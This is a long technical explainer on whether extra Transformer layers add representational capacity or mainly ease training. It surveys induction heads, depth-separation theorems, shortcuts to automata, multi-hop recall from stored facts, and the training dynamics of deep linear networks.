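# Does depth in Transformers mainly speed up learning, or does it increase what can be represented?

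## What it means for a Transformer to represent a function and to learn it

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an output for each one. In a language model, that output is a prediction of the next token. The network is mostly a stack of layers that share one design, but each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Depth is the number of layers the network applies in sequence on one pass from input to output. GPT-3, for example, has 96. Width is the size of the vector (the list of numbers) passed from one layer to the next for each token.

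Adding layers usually improves a Transformer, for which there are two possible explanations. Deeper models may have greater expressive capacity, meaning that their weights can be set to compute more functions. In that case, there are functions a shallow model could not compute however long it trained. Or deeper models may be easier to train. They may have better optimisation efficiency, meaning that they need fewer training steps or less compute to reach a given loss (the prediction error that training reduces). They may also have lower sample complexity, meaning that they need fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy on new ones. Either explanation could account for a shallow model scoring worse than a deep one, so telling them apart requires finding out why the shallow model did worse.

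### What a layer does

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes the role of depth easy to see. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. A token's residual stream is its embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no computing, but it lets layers pass information to each other, because what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

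A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every token. When it updates token i, it gives each token j a weight proportional to exp(q_i · k_j), scaled so that the weights sum to one. It then mixes information from the tokens in those proportions and adds the result to token i's stream. In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Most layers have several heads working in parallel.

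The other part, the feed-forward block, transforms each token's vector x separately into x + W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Heads in the same layer all read the stream as it stood when the layer began, so a head cannot use another head's output until the next layer. Depth therefore lets a model do look-ups that depend on earlier look-ups. Elhage and colleagues worked out the consequences for the smallest models, leaving out the feed-forward blocks. With no layers, a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". One layer adds what they call skip-trigrams, in which the current token B attends to some earlier token A, and the pair raises the probability of a third token C.

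### The induction head

A second attention layer makes a more general algorithm possible, which Elhage and colleagues named the induction head. It finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example baebcabebdea. The final token is a, the most recent earlier a is the sixth token, and b follows it, so the correct prediction is b.

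To get this right, the model has to attend from the final a to the b in seventh place. That b is distinguished by the token before it, which its own embedding doesn't record. With two layers, a head in the first can copy into every token's stream the identity of the token before it, so the b in seventh place carries the mark "came after a". A head in the second layer, working from the final a, then finds the latest token with that mark and copies it. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with a single head each and no feed-forward block are enough. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows that trained models do rely on the second layer for the answer. Cutting the first layer's heads off from the output, while leaving their marks in place for the second layer, lowered accuracy by 0.01 points, to 99.98%.

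Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed this mechanism through the training of small attention-only language models with one to six layers, each trained on about 10 billion tokens. At many points during training, they measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference is a rough measure of in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the text at hand while the weights stay the same. In every model except the one-layer one, the difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed in the same period.

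They then changed the architecture slightly, so that a head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it. This "smeared key" builds the first step of the algorithm into the attention mechanism, and with it a one-layer model did develop in-context learning. This is better evidence than the comparison of depths because it shows that the one-layer model was missing a single intermediate step, which a second layer is one way to supply. It still does not show whether the ordinary one-layer model could not represent a solution or merely failed to learn one.

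### Four ways for a shallow model to fall short

When a shallow model does worse than a deep one, one of four things may have happened, and discussions of depth often run them together:

- No setting of the shallow model's weights computes the function.
- Some setting does, but only if the model is enormously wide.
- Some setting does at a reasonable width, but training does not find it.
- Training finds it, but needs more steps or more examples than it would in a deeper model.

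Only the last is purely an effect on speed. When suitable weights exist but training never finds them, the model has enough capacity and the failure is one of learnability, meaning that gradient-based training does not reach a function the architecture can represent.

Parity is the clearest example of a function that a Transformer with too few layers cannot represent. It is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer Transformer computes parity, and two layers are known to be enough. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. Parity has average sensitivity n, because every flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity of any function that a one-layer Transformer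 computes grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors, so the model must make errors on parity once strings are long enough.

The theorem concerns one fixed model applied to strings of every length. If the length is fixed, a one-layer model with a wide enough feed-forward block can compute the function. Attention averages the bits, which gives the share of 1s, and the block then needs roughly one bend in its output for each possible count. So "impossible" often means that the required width grows without limit as inputs get longer, and the distinction between "impossible" and "possible with enormous width" is less sharp than it looks.

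The induction task is an explicit example of that growth in width. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model can solve it on n tokens only if heads × width × bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, with precision growing like log n. Similar results, called depth separations, exist for other tasks, including some on which Chen and Zou (2024) found, in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, that one attention layer can memorise but cannot generalise.

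The gap is exponential, but the bound is weak at ordinary sizes. The one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads and a width of 768. Their product is 9,216 even before multiplying by precision, which already exceeds the context length of 8,192 tokens. The theorem therefore does not rule out that such a model could solve the task, and cannot by itself explain why the model failed.

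Ordinary training can fail to find a function that a Transformer can represent. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two layers and four heads to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Training on questions and answers alone gave under 1% accuracy. They then trained the same architecture on examples with the intermediate steps written out, removing a few more steps at each epoch until only the question and answer remained. That model reached 100% accuracy, so two layers are enough to represent the solution.

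A deeper model, with 12 layers and 8 heads, also stayed under 1% accuracy. Under ordinary training, the model learned the outer digits of the product and then stalled on the middle ones, which depend on the most partial products. Training it to also predict a running partial sum removed the stall and gave perfect accuracy, without written-out steps.

Parity also seems to be hard to learn, even for models deep enough to represent it. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain that on long inputs, the weights that compute parity sit at very sharp minima of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that for long inputs these weights fill a region of zero volume, so random initialisation almost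 surely misses it. Their proof covers only where training starts, and any conclusion about where it can end is an inference, though in their experiments the bias towards insensitive functions did persist after training.

Whether a model never learns a function or only learns it slowly depends partly on how much data and computation are available. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a number passes through a chain of 2k permutations, half of them given in the input and half fixed, so that the model must store them in its weights. They show that log₂k + 1 layers can compute the answer exactly. But they also prove that a "statistical query" learner, a standard stand-in for gradient descent, needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation exponential in k if it sees only full-length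 chains. When the training data include shorter chains, the requirement becomes polynomial. In principle the first learner is only slow, but with long chains it would take too long to be practical.

### Why universal approximation does not settle the question

A universal approximation theorem states that networks of a given type can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves this for Transformers whose layers have a small fixed size, given enough layers. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023) proves it for a single attention layer with one head and feed-forward networks before and after it. Further layers might therefore seem to add no capacity.

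These theorems put no limit on the Transformer's size. The construction by Yun and colleagues cuts the space of inputs into small cubes of side δ and in effect stores the right output for each cube. For n tokens of d numbers each, this takes on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn)/n! layers. With ten tokens of two numbers each and cubes 0.1 wide, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ layers. They also show that no construction can do much better in the worst case, because describing an arbitrary continuous function takes that many numbers. The construction in *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) has a similar problem with width, since it uses an attention head for each region of the input space.

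Constructions like these are look-up tables, and they would work for nearly any architecture. For real models, it matters more which functions a given depth can represent efficiently. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, note that two layers suffice for universal approximation in ordinary feed-forward networks, but that some functions a three-layer network represents efficiently need exponential width in two layers. The theorems also assume inputs of a fixed length, so they do not contradict the impossibility result for parity. They prove only that suitable weights exist and do not address whether training would find them.

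### What a study has to control

An experiment that compares depths has to train every model to convergence, which is difficult because loss can stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, the deeper small models first pulled away from the one-layer model at an abrupt change one to three billion tokens into training. Someone who had stopped training before then would have concluded that a second layer made little difference. If training ends while a shallow model is still on a plateau, the experiment can instead overstate the benefit of depth.

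Comparing models of different depths can also confound depth with size. Olsson and colleagues kept the width of their small models at 768, so each added layer also added parameters and compute. In their larger models, width grew along with depth, and going from 4 to 40 layers took the parameter count from 13 million to 13 billion. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to see whether induction heads form in models of every size, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. Separating them requires widening the shallow model until it matches the deep one in parameters or in compute. Matching one does not necessarily match the other, so researchers should report which they used.

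The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, needs separate tuning at each depth because the best value usually changes as layers are added. Using one value for all depths favours whichever depth it suits. A deep model can then seem unable to represent a function when its training was only unstable, and a shallow one can seem to learn slowly because its steps were too small.

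A shallow model that levels off at a worse loss may be unable to represent a better solution, or training may have failed to find one. Telling these apart requires independent proof that the model can represent the solution. Sometimes a researcher can set the weights by hand, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects such constructions, including the induction head. Sometimes a different training recipe finds a solution in the same architecture, as with multiplication. Neither kind of proof is easy to get for ordinary text, because nobody can write down the function that a language model ought to compute. The proof then has to be indirect, such as a shallow model matching a deep one after training on the deep model's outputs.

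## Theorems on what shallow and deep Transformers can represent

The induction-head theorem compares one layer with two. Theorems about deeper Transformers at first seem to disagree about how many layers a task needs. Some tasks seem to need one more layer for each extra step, but for others that look just as sequential, about ten layers are enough for a thousand steps.

### Separation rank

*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) measures a network's capacity by how strongly it can make different parts of its input interact. The paper splits the tokens into two equal groups, A and B, and writes the network's output as a sum of terms, each a function of A alone times a function of B alone. The separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed. If a is a number from group A and b a number from group B, then ab has separation rank 1, a + b has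 rank 2, and (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² has rank 3. The higher the rank, the more the output can depend on interactions between the two groups.

They analysed a simplified Transformer with no softmax (the scaling that makes attention weights sum to one), no ReLU and no layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector). Each layer multiplies together three copies of its input, as query, key and value, so the output after L layers is a polynomial of degree 3^L. As long as the width is greater than 3^L, almost every setting of the weights gives a function whose separation rank is double-exponential in L, meaning that even the logarithm of the rank grows exponentially. The rank grows only polynomially with width, so a shallower network has to be wider than a deeper one to match it, by a factor that grows double-exponentially with the ratio of their depths.

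The width a shallower network needs to match a deeper one's rank depends on the gap in depth. Suppose the deep network has six layers, 12 heads and a width of 768. By the theorem's formulas, a two-layer network would need a width of about 3.5 × 10¹³ to reach the same rank, and a three-layer network about 15,000. For a four-layer network the required width is below 768, so the theorem does not show an advantage for six layers over four.

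This effect of depth ends once depth passes the base-3 logarithm of the width, which is 6.05 layers for a width of 768 and 8.6 for GPT-3's width of 12,288. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Beyond the threshold, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly in proportion to width × depth, so adding layers raises it no more than widening them does. Levine and colleagues prove that in this range a shallower network of polynomial width can reach a higher separation rank than the deeper one.

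That threshold comes from the simplified model, so it shouldn't be taken literally. In pretraining runs with ordinary Transformers, Levine and colleagues found that the width at which extra layers start to help grows exponentially with depth, but by about 6% per layer instead of threefold. To justify leaving out the ReLU, they cite an experiment that moved all the feed-forward blocks of a language model behind all its attention layers. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 18.63 to 18.82, while the best earlier recurrent network (one that reads its input token by token) had 29.2.

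A more basic limitation is that separation rank counts every term, however small. A function of very high rank can be very close to one of low rank, just as adding faint random noise to a low-rank matrix gives it full rank. The theorem therefore rules out a shallow network that computes exactly the same function as the deep one, but not one that approximates it closely.

### One attention layer against two

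Chen and Zou use four short sequences to prove that one attention layer cannot reliably answer questions whose answers are in the prompt. Each sequence gives the answers to two questions, a and b, and then repeats one of the questions.

| Sequence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| a = x b = y a = | x |
| a = y b = x b = | x |
| a = y b = x a = | y |
| a = x b = y b = | y |

At every position, the top two sequences together contain the same tokens as the bottom two. For example, each pair has one x and one y in third place, and one a and one b in seventh place. In Chen and Zou's model, the score of each possible answer is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends only on the token there and on the final token, which is always "=". Each answer's total score over the top pair therefore equals its total over the bottom pair. If all four answers were right, x would have a higher total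 than y in the top pair and a lower total than y in the bottom pair, which is impossible because the totals are the same for both pairs. The model must get at least one sequence wrong, so its accuracy on the four is at most 3/4, however many heads it has.

Two layers with one head each solve the task for any number of questions. The first layer merges each question with its answer into one vector, and the second finds the merged vector whose question matches the one at the end.

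The proof relies on the model having no feed-forward block and attention weights that need not sum to one, so that each position contributes separately. For softmax attention, Chen and Zou extend the result only to a single head. The four sequences encode XOR, a function of two yes-or-no facts that depends on whether they agree. Here the facts are the order of the two answers and which question comes last. A sum of separate terms cannot compute XOR, but a tiny feed-forward block can, so an ordinary one-layer Transformer could collect both facts at the last token and answer all four correctly. It is limited instead by how much information fits into the last token's vector, as it is on the induction task.

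They also built a three-layer network for a harder task, in which the model must recognise that two sequences follow the same pattern before it can look up the answer. They found in experiments that two-layer networks failed at this task, but did not prove that two layers cannot do it.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove a gap between what one and two layers can represent in a model with both softmax and feed-forward blocks. Given a list of T vectors, the network has to compute the smallest value of 2(1 + x·y) over all pairs x and y from the list. In a two-layer network, each token can find the partner that gives its smallest value in the first layer, and the output token can pick the smallest of these values in the second. Each search covers T items, although there are T² pairs. With one head per layer, a two-layer network needs on the order of 1/ε parameters to get within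 an error ε, whatever the length of the list.

In a one-layer network, the output token attends to the whole list once, and the feed-forward block has to do the remaining comparisons. Yu and colleagues prove that the network then needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^k parameters, where k = (T − 2H)/(H(n + 1) + 1) − 1 for H heads of dimension n. With 12 heads of dimension 64, k is about 0.3 at 1,024 tokens and 9.5 at 8,192, so the bound implies a large gap between shallow and deep networks only on long inputs.

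### Chained look-ups and pointer doubling

The induction task takes one look-up. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* chains k look-ups into the k-hop task. Each hop starts at a token, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, and moves to the token that followed it. The model must output the token it reaches after k hops. In baebcabebdea, the first hop goes from the final a to the b in position 7. The most recent earlier b is in position 4 and is followed by c, so the 2-hop answer is c. A third hop is impossible because there is no earlier c.

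Using pointer doubling, a Transformer can do the task in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, even though it seems to require k steps in a row. For k = 8, it takes five layers. In this example, p₀ is the starting token and p₁ to p₈ are the tokens along the chain.

| Layer | What every token in the prompt gains | Where p₀ now points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the identity of the token before it | nowhere yet |
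| 2 | a pointer one hop ahead | p₁ |
| 3 | a pointer two hops ahead | p₂ |
| 4 | a pointer four hops ahead | p₄ |
| 5 | a pointer eight hops ahead | p₈ |

The first two layers work like the induction head but also record the position of the token they find. In layer 3, p₀ attends to p₁ and copies its pointer, which leads to p₂. Every other token does the same, so p₂ now points to p₄. In layer 4, p₀ attends to p₂ and copies its pointer, which leads to p₄. In layer 5, p₀ attends to p₄, which now points to p₈, and copies that pointer together with the token at p₈. If k is not a power of two, each token keeps a second pointer that combines only the jumps that add up to k, such as 2 and 4 for k = 6.

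Doubling works because the tokens further along the chain do their own look-ups before p₀ reaches them. A thousand hops take 11 layers. The construction uses one head per layer and constant width, with numerical precision that grows logarithmically with the input length N. It allows an arbitrary function to transform each token's vector between layers, so the number of layers measures only communication between tokens. A recurrent network cannot double this way, and needs either k layers or a width of at least about N/k⁶, which is nearly proportional to N when k is small.

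The same paper argues that a Transformer cannot solve the k-hop task in far fewer than log k layers. The proof turns a Transformer into a protocol in which many computers with limited memory exchange messages in rounds, with each layer taking a constant number of rounds. It then encodes a graph, either one cycle of k nodes or two separate cycles of k/2 nodes, as a k-hop problem. Each edge becomes nine tokens, arranged so that two hops cross one edge. After k hops the walk has crossed k/2 edges, and it is back at its start only if there are two cycles. A Transformer that solved the task in far fewer than log k layers would therefore distinguish the two graphs in far fewer than log k rounds, which is impossible if the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture is true. The bound also assumes that width × heads grows more slowly than k, since a sufficiently wide network can gather the whole input into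 one token and do the rest of the computation there.

### Logarithmic depth for regular languages and graphs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove similar results for two broader problems. One is recognising a regular language, a set of strings that a finite automaton can identify. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each. For example, the strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language.

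Reading left to right takes n steps for n symbols. A network can use fewer because each symbol acts as a function from the automaton's current state to its next one, and composing functions gives the same result however they are grouped. The network can first compose neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so eight symbols take three rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

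They also prove a version for looped Transformers, which apply the same layers several times and so add computation without adding parameters. A block of eight layers, repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers, recognises the language for inputs of any length n with one fixed set of weights. An earlier proof of the log-depth result needed different weights for each length.

The other problem is graph connectivity, which is deciding whether a path leads from one given node to another. After ℓ rounds, the network stores whether a path of at most 2^ℓ edges joins each pair of nodes. Another round doubles this length, because two stored paths that meet at a midpoint form a path up to twice as long. The whole computation takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes.

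The formulas also show how large an input these constructions can handle at the depth of an ordinary model. With 32 layers, the regular-language construction handles strings of up to 64 symbols. The paper's introduction gives 107 because it ignores the rounding. With 80 layers, the limit is about 262,000. For graphs, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes, but only if the input also contains n³ blank tokens as working space, here more than two million, so the total computation is large even though the number of layers is small.

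Merrill and Sabharwal argue that depth must grow with the input length n, using a known limit on fixed-depth Transformers. Even if their width grows polynomially with n, these Transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Writing out intermediate steps does not remove this limit if the number of steps grows only like log n. Complexity theorists generally believe that graph connectivity and some regular languages lie outside TC⁰. If so, a fixed-depth Transformer would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve them.

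### One more layer for every block

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove a separation at every depth without relying on any conjecture. C-RASP is a small programming language that can combine information across positions only by counting. A program counts the positions so far that meet some condition, and it can compare such counts or nest one inside another. The program's depth is the number of levels of nesting. They prove that a C-RASP program of depth k can recognise a language exactly when a Transformer with k layers can, if the Transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that a width of about twice the number of variables in the program is enough.

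The languages that separate the depths consist of alternating blocks of a's and b's. L₃ contains strings such as aabba, with three blocks, and L₄ contains strings such as aabbab, with four. When a model reads such a string from left to right and has to track which block it is in, one layer can tell the third block from the first, because an a in the third block has a b somewhere before it. Telling the fourth block from the second takes a second layer, because the model has to find an earlier a that itself has an earlier b. In general, k layers can handle Lₖ₊₂ but not Lₖ₊₃.

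The proof removes one layer at a time. The first layer can only test inequalities between numbers of a's and numbers of b's. If a string is plotted as a path on a grid, stepping right for each a and up for each b, every such inequality becomes a straight line. Finitely many lines leave some large rectangle uncrossed. For strings whose middle part stays inside this rectangle, every first-layer test gives the same result throughout that part, so the layer contributes nothing there. Repeating the argument reduces the program to a single layer, which depends only on the numbers of a's and b's, not their order. But the remaining strings still differ in their order, which is a contradiction.

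In this setting, the depth needed grows linearly with the number of blocks, while pointer doubling covers a thousand hops in 11 layers. Precision probably explains the difference. A pointer is a position, and storing a position in an input of N tokens takes about log₂ N bits. The Transformers that Yang and colleagues analyse have a fixed number of bits per value, however long the input, so their tokens cannot store pointers. In exchange, the theorem describes a network whose weights stay the same at every input length, which is closer to how people use trained models. Yang and colleagues extend it to some common position encodings.

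### Which bounds depend on conjectures

The results by Levine, by Chen and Zou, by Yu and by Yang each restrict the model but rely on no unproved assumptions. But the lower bound of about log k layers for k hops assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The claim that fixed depth fails on regular languages assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve, and the claim about connectivity assumes a similar gap. The constructions showing that logarithmic depth is enough do not rely on any conjecture.

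Yang and colleagues also cite an unconditional trade-off between depth and width that Chen and others proved in 2025 for composing k + 1 functions given in the input. With k layers, the width has to grow polynomially with the length of the input, while with k + 1 layers it can grow as a power of the logarithm of the length. Such a large effect from one extra layer seems to conflict with pointer doubling. The likely explanation is the order of the input. In a language model, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a function that comes early in the prompt cannot be combined in advance with one that comes later. In the k-hop task, by contrast, every hop leads to an earlier token, which attention can reach.

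### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a solution that uses fewer layers than the task has sequential steps, so theorems about shortcuts give upper bounds on the depth a network needs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut. A Transformer can reproduce the automaton's states over T steps in about log T layers by composing the transition functions in pairs, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Its width only has to grow in proportion to the number of states.

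Many automata need even less depth. Liu and colleagues call constant-depth shortcuts, whose number of layers depends on the automaton but not on the length of the input, "surprisingly common". Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, an algebraic result that breaks automata down into simple parts. Automata called solvable have only two kinds of part: counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that hold a value until something overwrites it. One Transformer layer can simulate either kind. For a counter, attention adds up the inputs and the feed-forward block reduces the total modulo the counter's size. For a memory cell, attention finds the most recent overwrite.

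Special structure can reduce the required depth further. One example is a walker on a line of n squares who moves left or right at each step and stays put when a wall is in the way. A network can find the last time the walker was at a wall. No move is blocked after that, so the walker's position is that wall's position plus the right moves since then, minus the left moves. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any n, although the feed-forward block has to get wider as the input gets longer.

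In practice, a constant-depth construction can require a larger network than a log-depth one. The general construction for solvable automata has depth on the order of |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For ten states this is a few hundred layers, ignoring the constant factor, and some of the widths are exponential or worse in |Q|. Merrill and Sabharwal's log-depth network would need 73 layers for an input of 100,000 tokens. Depth that grows with the number of states is also consistent with the hierarchy of Yang and colleagues, since an automaton needs more states to track more blocks.

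Only the non-solvable automata seem to require depth that grows with length. The smallest have five states, and their input symbols rearrange those states in ways that combine to produce all 60 even permutations of five objects. Liu and colleagues prove that no Transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can simulate such an automaton on long inputs, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. These automata are why Merrill and Sabharwal write that fixed-depth Transformers cannot recognize all regular languages, though they can recognize many, including parity.

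For Markov chains too, the number of layers known to be sufficient has fallen. In a Markov chain of order m, the probabilities for the next token depend on the last m tokens. To predict from a prompt alone, a model has to find the earlier places where the same m tokens occurred and count what came next. An earlier construction used three layers for any m, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced this to two layers with one head each. The first layer's head can write a weighted sum of the previous m tokens into each token's vector, with weights that shrink like the place values of a decimal number. That vector then identifies the whole context, and the second layer only has to compare vectors, so a longer context requires more precision but no additional layers.

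A construction shows that some depth is enough for a task, but only a lower bound can show that the task needs it. For example, three layers seemed the natural depth for modeling higher-order Markov chains until someone found an encoding that needs fewer. Most lower bounds hold only for limited width, limited precision or a simplified form of attention.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

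Pointer doubling works only if every link of the chain has its own token in the prompt, and facts learned in training have no such tokens. For example, a prompt might ask for the teacher of the teacher of the teacher of Anna, where the model learned in training who taught whom. Only Anna's name is in the prompt, so the model has to look up her teacher in its weights before it can look up that teacher's teacher. The obvious method therefore uses at least one layer per hop, so the number of layers grows linearly with the number of hops, k.

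Doubling would require the model to combine "teacher of" with "teacher of" before applying the result to Anna, as the automaton construction does with functions. This takes little memory for an automaton because it has few states. But an arbitrary function from people to people takes about 133,000 bits for 10,000 people (10,000 × log₂ 10,000), while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits. The model could instead store separate tables in its weights for facts that are two or four steps apart, but with 20 different relations it would need 400 tables for two steps and 160,000 for four.

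These arguments concern resource use and do not prove that stored facts always need linear depth. In Wang and colleagues' task from the previous section, half of the permutations were fixed in the weights, yet log₂ k + 1 layers were enough.

In *Language Models Can Learn Implicit Multi-Hop Reasoning...*, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on depth that is linear in k: answering k-hop questions from stored facts takes at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of heads. They assume that the attention weights do not depend on which entity the question is about, which is plausible if only a name changes between prompts.

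The bound is linear in k, but the constant is tiny. For a small GPT-2 model (p = 16, d = 768, H = 12), the denominator is 1,179,648, so the theorem requires a second layer only when k exceeds about 1.2 million. If a trained model answers four-hop questions by doing one hop at a time in successive layers, this bound does not explain why. The explanation would have to come from the storage that combined facts require, the solutions training tends to find, or a stronger theorem.

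The induction-head bound had the same weakness at ordinary sizes. Both bounds rely on a limit to how much information a layer can pass on, and a real layer can pass on much more than a short task needs.

### Worst-case and typical functions

A depth separation concerns particular functions. Depth hardly matters for a typical function, in the sense of one chosen by tossing a coin for every possible input, because no network of realistic size, deep or shallow, can represent it. For 50-bit inputs, such a function takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) bits to describe, while GPT-3's 175 billion parameters hold about 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Depth helps with functions that have a structure it can exploit, such as long compositions of simple steps.

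The theorem by Levine and colleagues is about typical functions in a different sense, because it holds for almost every setting of the deep network's weights. A deep network with random weights will therefore almost surely compute a function that a much shallower one cannot match without being enormously wider. But training does not choose weights at random, and a trained network may compute a far simpler function than most of those its architecture allows.

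Most of the lower bounds apply to networks that have to be right on every input, so they don't rule out a shallow network that is wrong only on rare inputs. The block languages are an extreme example. Of the roughly 10³⁰ length-100 strings of a's and b's, only about 72 million consist of exactly six blocks starting with a, so a network with no attention layers could reject every string and still be right on almost all random inputs. To make depth matter, a test has to use strings with about the right number of blocks.

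For an automaton whose input symbols are the 60 even permutations of five objects, random inputs are as hard as any others. Between each pair of neighbours in any sequence of permutations, one can insert a random permutation followed by its inverse without changing the overall product. Merging each original permutation with the inserted ones beside it, and multiplying the last by another random permutation, makes the sequence completely random. The last multiplication can be undone afterwards. A shallow network that was right on nearly all random sequences could therefore solve every sequence with high probability, after some simple preparation of the input.

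Text probably contains problems of both kinds. A theorem about the hardest inputs is relevant to a language model's loss only to the extent that such inputs appear in its training data and the model can't guess their answers with less computation.

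## Theory of how depth changes training speed and data needs

Theorems about capacity do not show how quickly training reaches a function or how many examples it needs. Adding a Transformer layer usually changes both capacity and training. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) isolated the effect on training in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* by studying extra layers that add no capacity.

### Layers that compute nothing new

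Their networks are linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. A stack of N layers computes W_N···W₂W₁x. The product of these matrices is itself a matrix, so a single layer can compute the same function. The deep and shallow versions therefore have the same best possible loss, and any difference in training must come from how gradient descent moves the weights.

The effect is easiest to derive when the output is a single number. The one-layer model then predicts w·x, where w is a vector of weights. In the deep version, the hidden layers can be one unit wide without any loss of capacity. The first layer is then a vector v, each later layer is a single number a_j, and w = sv, where s = a₂a₃···a_N. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is sg, and the gradient for a_j is (s/a_j)(v·g).

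A gradient step with a small learning rate η changes |v|² by −2ηs(v·g), and it changes every a_j² by the same amount. If these squares are equal at the start, they stay equal, and they are nearly equal if all the weights start near zero. Let r² be their common value, so that |w| = r^N. The step then changes w by

−η [s²g + Σ_j (s/a_j)²(v·g)v].

Here s² = r^(2N−2). Each of the N − 1 terms in the sum equals r^(2N−2) times g∥, the part of the gradient that lies along w. Since r^(2N−2) = |w|^(2−2/N), the update is

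w ← w − η |w|^(2−2/N) (g + (N − 1) g∥).

The deep network therefore trains like a single layer with two changes to its gradient. Its steps get larger as w moves away from zero, and the part of the gradient along w is multiplied by N. Neither change depends on the hidden layers' width. Arora and colleagues compare these changes to an adaptive learning rate and to momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction they have already taken. They also prove that for N above 2, no penalty term added to the loss could produce the same updates.

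### When the extra layers speed up training

Whether this helps depends on the loss. Arora and colleagues consider a regression problem with two data points, (1, 0) with target y₁ and (0, 1) with target y₂. Suppose y₁ = 10 and y₂ = 1. The l_p loss raises each error to the power p, so with p = 4 and weights w₁ and w₂, the loss is ¼(w₁ − 10)⁴ + ¼(w₂ − 1)⁴.

In a single layer, each step multiplies the error e in either weight by 1 − ηe². The first error starts at 10, so the learning rate η can be at most 0.01 without overshooting. The second error starts at 1, so it shrinks by at most 1% per step, and more slowly as it gets smaller. It takes about 5,000 steps to fall to 0.1.

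With two layers, w first grows along the first axis, and each step multiplies the error in w₁ by about 1 − 2ηw₁(10 − w₁)². Since 2w₁(10 − w₁)² peaks at about 296, η can be at most about 0.0034. Once w₁ is near 10, the factor |w| multiplies the second weight's steps by 10. This gives the second weight an effective learning rate of 0.034, and its error falls to 0.1 in about 1,500 steps.

With p = 2, the two-layer network's advantage disappears. Each training step multiplies both of the single-layer network's errors by 1 − η, so with η = 1 it finishes training in one step. The two-layer network needs η to be at most 0.05 to avoid overshooting near w₁ = 10, and even at 0.05 its second error only halves at each step.

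For p above 2, the loss is steep far from the solution and nearly flat close to it, so a fixed step small enough for the steep part is too small for the flat part. The deep network's growing steps partly correct this. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) states that when p is 4, 6, 8 and so on, for any chosen factor, some regression problem has a larger speed-up, even if each method uses its best step size. This result applies to an idealised version of the deep network's updates.

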